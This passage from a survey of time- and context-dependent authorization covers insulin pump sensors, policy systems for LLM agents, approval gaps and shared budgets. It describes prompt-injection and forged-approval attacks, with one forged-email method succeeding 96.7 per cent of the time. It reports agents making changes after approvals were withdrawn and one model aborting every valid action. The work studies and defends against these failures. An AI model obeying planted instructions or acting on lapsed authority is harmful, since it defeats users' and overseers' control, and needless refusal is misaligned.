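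Some sensor errors have a known cause that the software can't detect, so the permission to automate depends on a fact that only the wearer or her doctor knows. Paracetamol can make the MiniMed 780G's sensor read too high, so Medtronic tells wearers who take it to set a higher temporary target and rely on blood tests for up to eight hours. People taking hydroxyurea, which can also raise sensor readings, are not allowed to use the Omnipod 5's algorithm.

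A second, independent measurement is the best defence against a wrong reading. Both manufacturers tell wearers to test their blood when the reading doesn't match how they feel, which helps only if they are awake and have symptoms. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) authorised the first wearable sensor that measures both glucose and ketones, the acids that build up when the body lacks insulin. A pump could in principle use the ketone measurement to check the glucose reading, since high ketones alongside a low glucose reading and a long pause in insulin would suggest that the glucose reading is false. But fasting can also raise ketones, so this combination should prompt a blood test before a dose.

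A pump could also check whether its sensor has been recalled. Abbott identified the affected sensors by serial number and asked wearers to look theirs up on a website. Software that already knows the serial number could do this automatically and block dosing based on a recalled sensor's readings. But this check could not have worked before Abbott published the list, and by then about half of the affected US sensors had expired or been used.

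## Software agents: policies written for the task and the place

An insulin pump does one job, so its manufacturer can write the rules for it in advance. A software agent built on a large language model takes on whatever its user asks, and an action that one request justifies may be a serious breach under another. Suppose an agent at a clinic in Munich makes this tool call, an instruction to another program:

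send_record(patient = 114, to = Dr Vogt)

The same call can be proper or improper, depending on facts that the call itself does not show. If the patient's doctor is referring him to Dr Vogt, a cardiologist in Hamburg, the call is proper. If the doctor is referring somebody else, it discloses the wrong person's record. If a stranger triggered the call by planting a sentence in an email, it is theft. If Dr Vogt keeps her files on a server in Virginia, the call may break a rule about where health data can go.

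Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity provides terms for describing these differences. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), whether a flow of information is appropriate under the theory depends on its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the conditions that authorise the flow, such as consent or a legal duty. They extend the theory from disclosures to an agent's actions in general. Territory is not one of the five parameters, though a law on where data may go would fit under the transmission principle.

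### A rule that keeps health records in Germany

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, can express such a limit as a test on attributes. In this invented example, the clinic has promised its patients that their records will stay in Germany:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"sendRecord",
    resource is HealthRecord
)
unless {
    context has destination &&
    resource has territory &&
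    resource.territory.contains(context.destination)
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the rule covers everyone because it sets no condition on the principal. Each record has a list of countries, "territory", which here contains only "DE". The destination is the country the record would go to. Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits, so the clinic also needs a rule that permits its referral agent to send records. A "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, so Cedar doesn't need the explicit priorities of the traffic rules.

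| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | referral agent | referral agent |
| Record | patient 114, territory "DE" | patient 114, territory "DE" |
| Recipient | cardiologist in Hamburg | transcription service in Virginia |
| Destination | "DE" | "US" |
| Does the "forbid" rule apply? | no | yes |
| Decision | allow | deny |

The two "has" tests ensure that the ban applies when a request gives no destination. Without them, the missing destination would cause an error in the "forbid" rule. Cedar skips rules that cause errors, so only the "permit" rule would remain, and the record would go out.

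Because the territory is an attribute of the record, a hospital group with clinics in several countries could use the same rule in all of them. But Cedar relies on the calling program to supply the destination's location, which can be hard to establish. An address ending in ".de" may lead to a mailbox in Ireland. An American company that runs a server in Frankfurt may be subject to US courts as well as German ones. The clinic has to decide which of these facts its promise is about before anyone can write the rule.

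### A policy for each task

The territorial limit might stay the same for years, but most limits on an agent depend on its current task. The referral agent may need to send one record to one doctor this morning and have no reason to send anything this afternoon. Nobody could write rules by hand for every request, so Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose a system called Conseca, in which a language model writes a policy for each request and ordinary software enforces it.

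In one example, Alice asks an agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The model writes rules that let the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at work.com, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The agent may not delete anything. Each rule comes with a reason in plain English that Alice or an auditor can check. The software compares every command with the rules. If it refuses a command, it returns the reason so the agent can try something else.

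The model that writes the policy receives the request, the tools' documentation and facts the developer has marked as trusted, such as usernames and the time. It doesn't receive the contents of the emails, so an instruction hidden in one (a prompt injection) may mislead the agent but cannot change the policy.

This isolation makes some tasks difficult. If Alice asks the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, the model has to write a policy without knowing what the tasks are. The software also enforces rules strictly even when they are bad. For example, a pattern that matches "@work.com" anywhere in an address would accept eve@work.com.example.net.

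Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the model revise the policy as the agent learns more. In their example, a user asks an agent to do what an email headed "TODOs for the week" says, and the policy develops in steps:

1. At first, the agent may only search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack.
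3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice, and the model limits posts to that name.
4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model, it proposes adding the tool for sending email.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old one did not. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, performs this test. The third step passes. The second and fourth add permissions, so they need approval, either from a person or from a setting that the user chose beforehand.

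An attacker therefore can't widen the policy without the approver's consent. But the solver can't distinguish the useful addition in the second step from the theft in the fourth, because both are expansions that come from an email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), one source of outside criticism, warns that malicious tool results may lead Progent to relax its limits. The approval step addresses this risk only if the approver sometimes refuses.

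### Rules about what has already happened

Another approach is to fix the rules beforehand but let them refer to later events. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, a preprint from October, give the example of a user who asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A plain list of allowed tools would have to include the one for sending money, and the agent could then send any amount to anyone. A Sapien policy for this request would look roughly like this:

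list_transactions@t . send_money(recipient and amount match a payment in t from last week)

The dot means "followed by", and @t stores the result of the first call under the name t. The agent can't send money until it has read the transactions. It can then make one payment to someone who paid the user last week, for the amount that person paid.

Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, whose states record how far the agent has got, and stores results alongside it. When the agent proposes a call, the software checks whether any step from the current state allows it. The transactions supply values for the rule but can't change it, whereas Progent's model would have to read them and propose a new policy.

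When a user delegates part of the task to an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page, the policy contains a gap that the model fills in after the agent fetches the page. Sapien can also ask a language model yes-or-no questions about meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. A wrong "yes" removes one safeguard, but the fixed rules on tools, order and recipients still apply.

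### How much harm they block, and at what cost

The AgentDojo and ASB benchmarks test how well agents resist planted instructions. Toolathlon has longer tasks and more than 600 tools, and the Sapien team added attacks to it.

| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | 20 office tasks | no rate measured | 12.0 tasks completed, against 14.0 with no policy |
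| Progent | AgentDojo | 1.0%, against 39.9% without it | about the same, according to its designers |
| Progent | ASB | 3.9%, against 70.3% without it | about the same, according to its designers |
| Sapien | AgentDojo, 949 attacks | 4.8% to 6.8% | one to five fewer of 97 tasks completed |
| Sapien | Toolathlon, 212 attacks | 35.4% | success rate within 4% of that with no policy |

The evidence that Conseca blocks harm comes from a single planted email, which asked the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding, except when the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian also tested two fixed policies. With a policy that banned only deletion, the agent completed 12.2 tasks but still forwarded the messages. It completed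 no tasks with a policy that banned every change.

Progent's 1.0 per cent and Sapien's roughly 6 per cent are not comparable. Shi and colleagues planted instructions and counted how often an agent running on GPT-4o carried them out. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This test is much harsher, and every attack succeeds if there is no policy. A plain list of allowed tools let through 13 to 17 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo and 68 per cent on Toolathlon, where the attacks use tools that the task needs. Rules about past actions therefore seem to help most on Toolathlon.

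The Progent figures don't measure how well its approval step works, because the team automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. The low rates must come from the policies the model wrote. Even the first policy, with no updates, cut the rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 2.5 per cent. When people reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero, and only 6 per cent of updates needed their approval. GPT-4o is also an old model. The later Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed only 6.8 per cent of the planted instructions without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it.

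Some of the lost tasks failed because the model had guessed wrongly about data it couldn't see. For example, one Sapien policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Writing the policies also takes time. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. Of the AgentDojo attacks that Sapien failed to block, 82 per cent depended on the meaning of some text, which a fixed rule cannot check.

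The designers ran all of these tests themselves. The Conseca paper appeared at a peer-reviewed workshop, while the Progent and Sapien papers are preprints.

### Where does jurisdiction come in?

None of the three systems' task policies would reliably keep patient 114's record in Germany on their own. A doctor who types "send this record to Dr Vogt" doesn't say where the record may go, and a model given little more than her request has little basis for adding a limit. The clinic would do better with a fixed rule that overrides the task policy.

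Progent's "generic policies" can hold this rule. They apply first, and a task's policy can't permit what they forbid. The clinic would have to write the rule as a ban, though, because a generic rule that explicitly allowed sending records within Germany would end the check before the task's policy was consulted. The agent could then send any record to any German address, whatever its task. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) goes further and has developers write all the context-dependent policies before release, with automated help. This works well for territorial limits, which someone can review in advance, but less well for tasks that nobody foresaw.

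Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, specifies what a control layer for agents has to do. The specification sorts the difficult actions into four categories:

| Category | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | deleting the production database | deny, whatever the context |
| Denied in context | emailing an outsider just after reading customers' personal data | deny, although the policy allows each step |
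| Allowed in context | deleting records after the user asked to "clean up my test data" | allow or ask a person to confirm, although the default is to deny |
| Deferred | changing passwords or keys at an unusual time, with no clear reason | suspend until more information arrives |

Deferral resembles the "escalate" answer in Fernandez's scheme. The middle two categories depend on comparing the action with the user's original request. Errico suggests using a score called "semantic distance" to track how far the agent has drifted. An ordinary policy engine can compare this score with a threshold, but it can't check whether the score is right.

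One of Errico's sample rules blocks email to addresses outside the organisation once the agent has read personal data. It would stop a theft made up of two individually permitted steps, but it wouldn't stop the clinic's agent from sending a record to a colleague at a branch abroad. Errico defines an action by its tool, operation, parameters, identity, session history and time. A programmer could include a country among the parameters, but the definition doesn't require one. Errico is an independent researcher, and the preprint describes requirements rather than a tested system.

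Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, comes closer to a territorial check by listing the boundaries that an action may cross. The list has ten fields:

- the type of destination, whether it is public, who owns it, and which organisation's workspace it belongs to;
- where the account and the client software come from, for example whether the account is a company or a personal one;
- whether the action writes to an outside system, whether the data is sensitive, and whether the action can be undone;
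- whether an approval can really stop the action before it takes effect.

The ten fields don't include jurisdiction either. If the agent copied the record from a company account to the clinic's own private storage, all ten could be the same for a server in Frankfurt and one in Virginia. Wang's software can also record the destination's host name and might use it to look up a country. But a territorial rule like the Cedar one also needs the record's territory, to compare with the destination's country.

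Wang tested the software on 96 recorded actions, and each time it chose correctly whether to allow the action, simulate it first, ask for approval or block it. Without the boundary list it got 84 right. The actions came from only 24 templates, each replayed in four kinds of software, so the 12 errors could stem from three templates. The paper is a preprint, and Wang, who works for a company, built both the software and the test and has withheld the test cases, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

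### When the context is false

Every rule above depends on facts that somebody has to supply. Suppose the clinic's agent receives an email saying that the head of cardiology has approved a transfer and that the recipient's server is in Hamburg. Sending the record is proper if both statements are true, but a breach if a thief made them up. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a similar example, an email that requests a travel refund and claims the department head's approval. A filter that looks for hidden instructions may not flag such an email, and a defence that ignores everything in incoming emails will also ignore genuine approvals.

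They argue that this problem has no general solution. If a genuine approval and a forged one look identical to the agent, it acts on each with the same probability p. It therefore carries out the forged request with probability p and refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 1. An agent that acts on only a tenth of such requests will refuse nine tenths of the genuine ones.

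Forgery also works in practice. In their tests, a program that repeatedly rewrote its emails got an assistant to send unauthorised messages in 96.7 per cent of cases, most often by inventing an earlier message from the user.

The argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The authors say their preprint proof doesn't establish that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, because that depends on what the agent can verify. Bagdasarian also helped design Conseca and Sapien, and the paper treats contextual policies as an early step towards a solution, so it isn't a case for abandoning them.

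### Facts from authenticated sources

Designers can respond by accepting context only from authenticated sources. Conseca and Sapien do this by restricting what the policy-writing model sees. Errico requires a system to validate identity claims against trusted sources and to check that the claims are recent and have not been revoked.

*The Shape of Context in Agentic Authorization*, a 2026 blog post, applies the idea to chains of agents. In its example, a person asks an agent to reconcile an invoice but not pay it. That agent calls a second one, which uses a tool to read from a finance system. The finance system must receive the person's genuine limit so that it can refuse a payment even if an agent in the chain proposes one. Under the post's proposal, language models can help collect and summarise the facts, but a readable, deterministic policy should make the final decision.

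*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes placing the check in the network, where the agent can't bypass it. A function would examine each transfer's sender, recipient, task and data labels. One of those labels could be the record's territory.

More simply, the clinic's staff could keep a register of recipients and the country of each one's server. The checker would take the destination from the register, never from the agent or an email, so a forged claim about a server in Hamburg would have no effect. A genuine cardiologist who isn't on the register would have to wait until someone added her, but for a planned referral that is probably a delay of an hour or so. Because servers seldom move, their location is one of the easier facts to authenticate, much easier than consent a patient gave over the phone ten minutes ago.

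Designers can also trust too much. Conseca's prototype treats all file and folder names as trusted, though a stranger may have named an attachment that the user downloaded. Tsai and Bagdasarian themselves point out that even an email address could contain hidden instructions. If a user tells Sapien to follow a to-do list that an attacker can edit, the attacker's tasks become part of the policy. Even an authenticated statement may be false. A signature proves that a message came from Dr Vogt's practice, but she may be mistaken about the country where her provider stores her files.

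## Software agents: approvals that lapse before the act

Suppose a company lets a software agent fix a bug on its website. The agent edits the code, runs the tests and, at 14:00, reads a record showing that the release manager has approved this version for publication. She withdraws the approval at 14:02, and the agent publishes the version at 14:03. The publishing service confirms that the files are the ones the agent tested, and reports success.

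Every fact here was true when the agent read it, and nothing was forged, unlike in the email about a server in Hamburg. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, ran a very similar test with real bugs from an open-source project. Three of the five models he tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, finished the work reliably. When the publishing service did not check the approval, these three published in all 12 runs in which the owner had withdrawn it, and their code passed its tests each time.

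### The gap between check and use

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. A system confirms that a condition holds, the condition changes, and the system acts as if it still held. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it.

The gap between checking an action and carrying it out is longer in agents than in ordinary programs because a language model has to read one tool's result before it calls the next. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average of 1.7 seconds between two calls. If a person has to approve the action, the gap can last hours. Yet only two of the 39 papers that Rashidi (2026) surveyed in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* deal mainly with this gap. Rashidi also describes a flaw of this kind, since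 fixed, in the coding agent Claude Code, which could run a project's code before the user had confirmed that the project was trustworthy.

### A three-step proof

Fernandez, whose admissibility test Adm(s, a) the first section introduced, argues that no system that checks and acts in separate steps can guarantee that its actions are admissible. The proof constructs one bad sequence of events:

1. In state s, action a is admissible. The checker returns "allow", and the system records the answer.
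2. Something outside the system changes the state to s*, in which a is inadmissible.
3. The system performs a, because the record still says "allow".

An atomic system evaluates the rule and makes the change in one step, so nothing can happen in between. The action is admissible if the system acts before the outside event, but if it tries to act afterwards, the checker reads s* and blocks the action.

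The assumptions already contain most of this conclusion. Fernandez assumes that outside events can make an action inadmissible, that they can occur between the check and the act, and that the system can neither block nor foresee them. Given these assumptions, reaching the conclusion only requires describing a sequence in which the action passes the check, an outside event makes it inadmissible, and the system then performs it.

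The stated assumptions are also slightly too weak. They require an action that the checker allows and an action that is inadmissible after some outside event, but these need not be the same action. A system in which reading a log is always admissible and deleting it never is meets both requirements, yet a separate checker never makes a mistake there. The proof needs a single action that is admissible now and that an outside event can make inadmissible, as publishing is in the example. Adding this assumption is easy, and most systems that share data would satisfy it.

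The argument is still useful because it rules out some tempting remedies. A more detailed policy doesn't help, since the checker gave the right answer for the state it read. Checking again just before acting narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Locks and database transactions work, but Fernandez counts them as ways of building an atomic system, so they don't contradict the theorem. By the same standard, the clinic's Cedar rule in the last section is a separate check, because Cedar returns a decision and another program sends the record. The clinic could fix this by evaluating the rule inside the step that sends the record.

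Escalating to a person does not solve the problem, because the approval and the act are still separate steps. If the release manager clicks "approve" at 15:00 and the agent publishes at 15:01, publishing may have become inadmissible in between. Fernandez proves that escalation preserves the guarantee only if the system tests admissibility again in the same step that carries out her decision.

Developers can easily miss this when they use LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. Its approval feature pauses the agent, waits for a person, and then runs the approved call without rechecking the facts behind the approval. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the owner changed something during the pause, and LangChain carried out all 28 affected writes. The model couldn't have prevented this because it had no turn between the change and the write.

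### Making the gap smaller

Shortening the gap between approval and act may be enough if changes happen at random. If something invalidates an approval about once a day on average, the chance of that happening is about 1 in 49,000 during a 1.77-second gap and about 4 per cent during an hour's wait. But an attacker who can choose when to make the change may need only a very short gap.

Lilienthal and Hong tested ways to reduce the risk on TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks had a possible gap between a check and a use. They tried three defences with GPT-4o:

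- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25 per cent of the vulnerable reference plans, and 14 per cent of those the agent actually produced.
- Fusing two calls into one tool cut the gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

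The 12 per cent is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14 per cent of 55 is about 8 runs, or 12 per cent of 66. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs. Even if both figures are correct, the improvement is about three tasks, with a model that is now old. The fused tool is the most promising part, but when a tool reads data and writes 0.08 seconds later, the data can still change in between unless the tool also locks it.

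### Five kinds of evidence

An atomic check also has to test the right things. Santos-Grueiro proposes "commit-time authorization", which requires a complete and current justification at the moment a change becomes permanent. A justification has up to five parts:

| Evidence | In the release example |
|---|---|
| Grant | the manager's approval is still live and names this release |
| Premise | the facts behind the approval still hold, such as the version of the website it will replace |
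| Dependency | the required tests have finished |
| Binding | the files, destination and operation are the ones she approved |
| Eligibility | nobody has cancelled the task that produced the request |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, while the other three depend on the action.

All the parts have to belong to the same justification. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for the new version and later revokes approval 4, but nobody revokes approval 3.

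| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Still live? | yes | no |
| Given for the current version? | no | yes |

A checker that looks for a live approval finds approval 3. If it then looks separately for evidence that matches the current version, it finds the evidence from approval 4. Both results are correct and current, but no live approval covers version 8.

In symbols, with ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", the faulty check is

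∀ condition ∃ justification that meets it

and the correct one is

∃ justification ∀ condition, the justification meets it

The checker enforces the second version by rejecting any set of evidence that mixes justifications, which it detects from the justification identifier attached to each piece. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) had already required each action to rest on a single live "lease", a temporary grant of authority. Santos-Grueiro extends the idea to facts held by different services.

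The rule also prevents some needless refusals. If two managers have each approved the release and one withdraws, the other's approval is still a complete justification, so the agent may publish.

Choosing the premises is harder. A version number is convenient because it changes whenever anyone edits the record, but many edits are harmless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that an agent is about to put into use. An audit note and a failed validation both advance the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes it unsafe to use. Checking the validation result itself would distinguish them, but then the designer has to know every fact that matters. A version number also covers changes to the record that nobody thought of.

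### Reservations that expire

If one database holds both the approval and the website, the publishing service can lock them, check the approval and publish in one step. But often the approval is in another company's system, which the publishing service can't lock. Any answer it gets about the approval may be out of date before it publishes.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation. The approval service checks the justification and issues a signed permit for one exact action. The permit has an expiry time and a single-use number. The publishing service checks the permit and uses it up in the same step as the publication.

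The manager can still change her mind after the approval service has issued the permit. The design limits how long that can matter. Let τ be the permit's lifetime, and suppose each service's clock is within ε of the true time. If the approval service issues the permit when its clock reads T, the true time is at least T − ε. The publishing service accepts it until its own clock reads T + τ, when the true time is at most T + τ + ε. The publication therefore happens no later than

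τ + 2ε

after the permit was issued. With a lifetime of 10 seconds and clocks accurate to 0.05 seconds, that is 10.1 seconds. The bound works like an age limit on a glucose reading, except that here the old information is an approval.

With a shorter lifetime, withdrawals take effect sooner, but more permits expire before they are used. In one test, sixteen workers shared a single program and took a median of 342 milliseconds to use their permits, so almost none of the 100-millisecond permits led to a completed action. When each worker had its own program and the workers were changing different records, more than 95 per cent of the 100-millisecond permits led to a completed action, as did nearly all of the 300-millisecond permits.

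Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily withdraw its authority. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) lists what a long task can leave behind, including queued jobs, scheduled jobs and credentials that the agent has passed to others. A payment may already be waiting at the bank when someone cancels it. Expiring permits help only if every action taken through these jobs and credentials requires a permit.

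### Seventeen advisories

Seventeen security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code are evidence that real products have these problems. Each describes a flaw, since fixed by the vendor, in which the product did something that the user's approval or the operator's policy didn't cover.

In five of them, something changed after the approval. For example, a user could approve a script, and OpenClaw would still run it after someone had rewritten it. The other twelve required no such change. OpenClaw might show the user a command without some of its arguments and then run it in full, or apply an approval for one machine to another.

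These twelve are failures of binding. An atomic check limited to whether the approval was still live would have missed them, because in each case it was still live. This suggests that developers should make approvals exact as well as current, but the proportions may not be typical, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw. None of the advisories involves the mixed evidence of the ticket example, which appears only in cases Santos-Grueiro constructed.

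### Do agents notice?

An agent that noticed a withdrawn approval could stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that involved permanent changes to records. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Each task ran with two different changes to the facts, for 36 cases per model. The agent either received no signal, received a notice with the result of its preparation, or had a tool for checking the current status.

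The table shows how many cases ended with the task completed through an unauthorised change. No protective check was in place.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Anthropic's safety filter refused many of Fable's requests, so its figures cover only the cases it answered.)

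The column without a signal overstates how careless the models were, because they could detect only 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary tools. Even in those 14 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol made 8 unauthorised changes and Gemma made 13.

The status tool helped only agents that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 of 36 cases, Sonnet in 12, Gemma in 6 and Qwen in none. Notices probably worked better because they don't depend on the agent becoming suspicious. But in 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the notice came too late because the model had sent the change together with the preparation.

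Warnings can also make an agent too cautious. In a narrower test, the models received a record with a validation result and had to commit or abort the action. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4 of 215 invalid actions, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones. Its stated reason was the need for another check, which the test didn't allow.

Benchmarks that check only the final result can miss an agent acting on a withdrawn approval. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In 12 runs by Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet, the approval was withdrawn just before the change. The agent went ahead in all 12, and the official scorer gave it full marks because it checks only the final database.

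When a service enforced the rule, agents could often still do something useful. In the release test, agents had instructions to publish to a separately approved test site if they lost approval for the live one. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published there in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other.

### The delay and the limits of the proofs

Compared with a simpler checker that received the same evidence, Santos-Grueiro's checker, CommitGate, added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check and, on average, less than a millisecond to a complete process of 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures don't measure the delay relative to having no check at all. The machines were close together, so services on different continents would take longer. Still, the difference would be negligible for an agent that spends seconds on each step.

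Lean, a proof-checking program, verified that in Santos-Grueiro's model every change has a complete and valid justification when it takes effect. The proof assumes that every change passes through the protected service, that the service checks and acts in one step, and that the policy lists every relevant fact. An administrator's script that writes directly to the website, or a policy that omits the test requirement, would break the guarantee. The ticket example also assumes that approval services label their evidence accurately. The proofs don't cover the working software or its recovery from a crash.

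CommitGate allowed no unauthorised changes in the tests, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the service and the judge applied the same rule and the designer ran the tests. Santos-Grueiro reports that Shu, who designed a competing system, built a version of the method from its description and found that 44.5 per cent of its commits were invalid. Shu used a different policy and service, so the figure may be of little use in judging the original.

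### Many agents, one budget

Agents that each have a valid approval can together exceed a limit they share. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day. Two agents each want to transfer one credit, from different accounts. Both read the total as 9 and go ahead, which brings it to 11. A database that checks only for two writes to the same account does not detect a conflict.

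More checking by each agent doesn't help if each can see only its own spending. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves this with a similar example and gives two remedies. A central ledger can check the total whenever an agent spends, or the team can divide the budget in advance. If each agent gets five credits, for example, neither can spend six even if the other spends nothing.

Peng and Wu tested the ledger approach with 256 transfers and a budget that covered 50. When the program looked up the total, got a decision from Cedar and then made the transfer, an average of about 81 went through. Their own system, MasuGate, protected the total from the time of the check until the transfer was complete, and exactly 50 went through. Cedar correctly evaluated the totals it was given, so the extra transfers were not due to a fault in Cedar.

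A single lock on everything would also work, but it would make unrelated teams wait for each other. In a test where each transfer took 10 milliseconds of work, MasuGate's separate locks for each budget allowed 86 transfers a second, compared with 53 with a single lock.

Human approval makes the choice harder. Suppose a manager needs an hour to decide on a purchase that would use the last of the budget, and another agent wants the same money in the meantime. The system has three options:

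- It can let the other agent spend the money and check again when the manager answers. She may then approve a purchase that the team can no longer afford.
- It can hold the budget and make the other agent wait for her decision.
- It can reserve the money for her purchase and refuse the other agent at once.

In Peng and Wu's tests, checking again never broke the limit, but every pending approval was useless by the time it arrived. Holding and reserving preserved all of them. Reserving seems better when the other agent could buy something cheaper or use another budget. If the manager often says no, though, checking again may be better, because the reserved money goes unused for an hour each time.

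*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces reservations of this kind to O'Neil's escrow method for databases, published in 1986. They are harder to set for software agents because nobody knows in advance exactly what a call to a language model will cost. In one test in *Token Budgets* (2026), three agents shared a budget of 60 units and each had to reserve 31, so only one could proceed, although each call actually cost 1 unit. The paper also catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets.

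Lost messages cause a different problem. If an agent reserves six credits, places an order and receives no reply, the order may have failed or may still go through. Returning the credits to the budget risks spending them twice. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) therefore quarantine such credits. This protects the limit, but somebody eventually has to find out whether the order went through.

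### When the act takes time

A physical act can't be one indivisible step. A drone's descent from fifty metres takes 25 seconds, and no lock stops people from walking underneath. The outside events Fernandez describes can therefore always occur between the check and the end of the act.

What a designer can do is check a stronger condition. If the act takes time Δ, the system can require

Adm(s′, a) for every state s′ that the world could reach from s within Δ

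The robot arm's separation distance already works this way, by leaving room for the person's movement until the arm stops.

The stronger condition works only if there is a limit on how fast the world can change. People's top speed limits how far they can move within Δ, but a manager can withdraw an approval at any moment, so the condition would forbid every act that needs approval. A reservation avoids this because the approval service must honour it until it expires. A drone delivering a parcel might therefore need a safety margin for the people below and a reservation for its permission to land.

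The atomic check still belongs at the last moment when the system can withhold the effect, which Santos-Grueiro calls the commit boundary. If a drone drops a parcel from 20 metres, that moment is the release. The parcel takes two seconds to fall, and someone running at 5 m/s covers ten metres in that time. If the camera image is already a second old at release, the clear area has to extend 15 metres from the landing spot. During a descent, each of the two-second image checks is such a moment, because the drone can still stop and climb.

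An act can be divided only where stopping is acceptable. A car that takes 3.5 seconds to cross a junction shouldn't stop in the middle because its permit has expired, so the permit has to last until the car is clear, and a withdrawal should apply to the next junction. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes authority that shrinks instead of disappearing, with the example of a trading agent that can lose the right to make trades but keep the right to recommend them. Similarly, a drone that lost permission to deliver would need to keep permission to climb and fly home.

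There is little evidence on physical systems. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, lists four things to establish before a command reaches the hardware: that the system's picture of the world is reliable, that the action is physically possible, that it satisfies the task's constraints, and that someone could reconstruct the decision later. It found little work on a single checkpoint that tests all four.

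Software reservations also need adapting when they cover a physical space. If two delivery drones share a landing pad, a ledger can assign it to one of them in an atomic step. But if that drone lands and loses contact, and its reservation simply expires, the ledger would assign the pad to the other drone while the first was still on it. The pad has to stay in quarantine, like Zhu and Wang's credits, until a camera or a person confirms that it is empty.

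## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to model them

The table sets the eight cases side by side.

| Case | Who supplies the condition | How long it stays valid | If it is unknown | Effect of an emergency | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic law | lawmakers and courts; the car's sensors | until the law changes or the car crosses a border | the general rule stands | widens, for example to make way for an ambulance | stay in lane or wait at the line |
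| Road closures | an emergency official | the duration in the message, plus any extension | California's law doesn't specify | narrows | leave the area, or stop |
| Emergency overrides | a timer (Autoland) or a clinician | as long as the emergency lasts | act as if the emergency is real | widens | return control to the pilot; keep the record closed |
| Drones | the aviation authority (zones); the operator (risk) | the zone's published period; no limit for population figures | do not take off | narrows, unless the emergency services give permission | stay on the ground, or land |
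| Robot arms | distance sensors | a fraction of a second | assume a person walking at 1.6 m/s | no special rule | slow down or stop |
| Insulin pumps | a glucose sensor; the wearer, for meals | minutes | stop adjusting the dose to readings | no special rule | a background dose |
| Agents' task policies | the user's request and trusted records | one task | refuse | no special rule | try another way or ask the user |
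| Agents' approvals | the person who approves | until withdrawn, or seconds for a permit | refuse | no special rule | use an approved alternative or stop |

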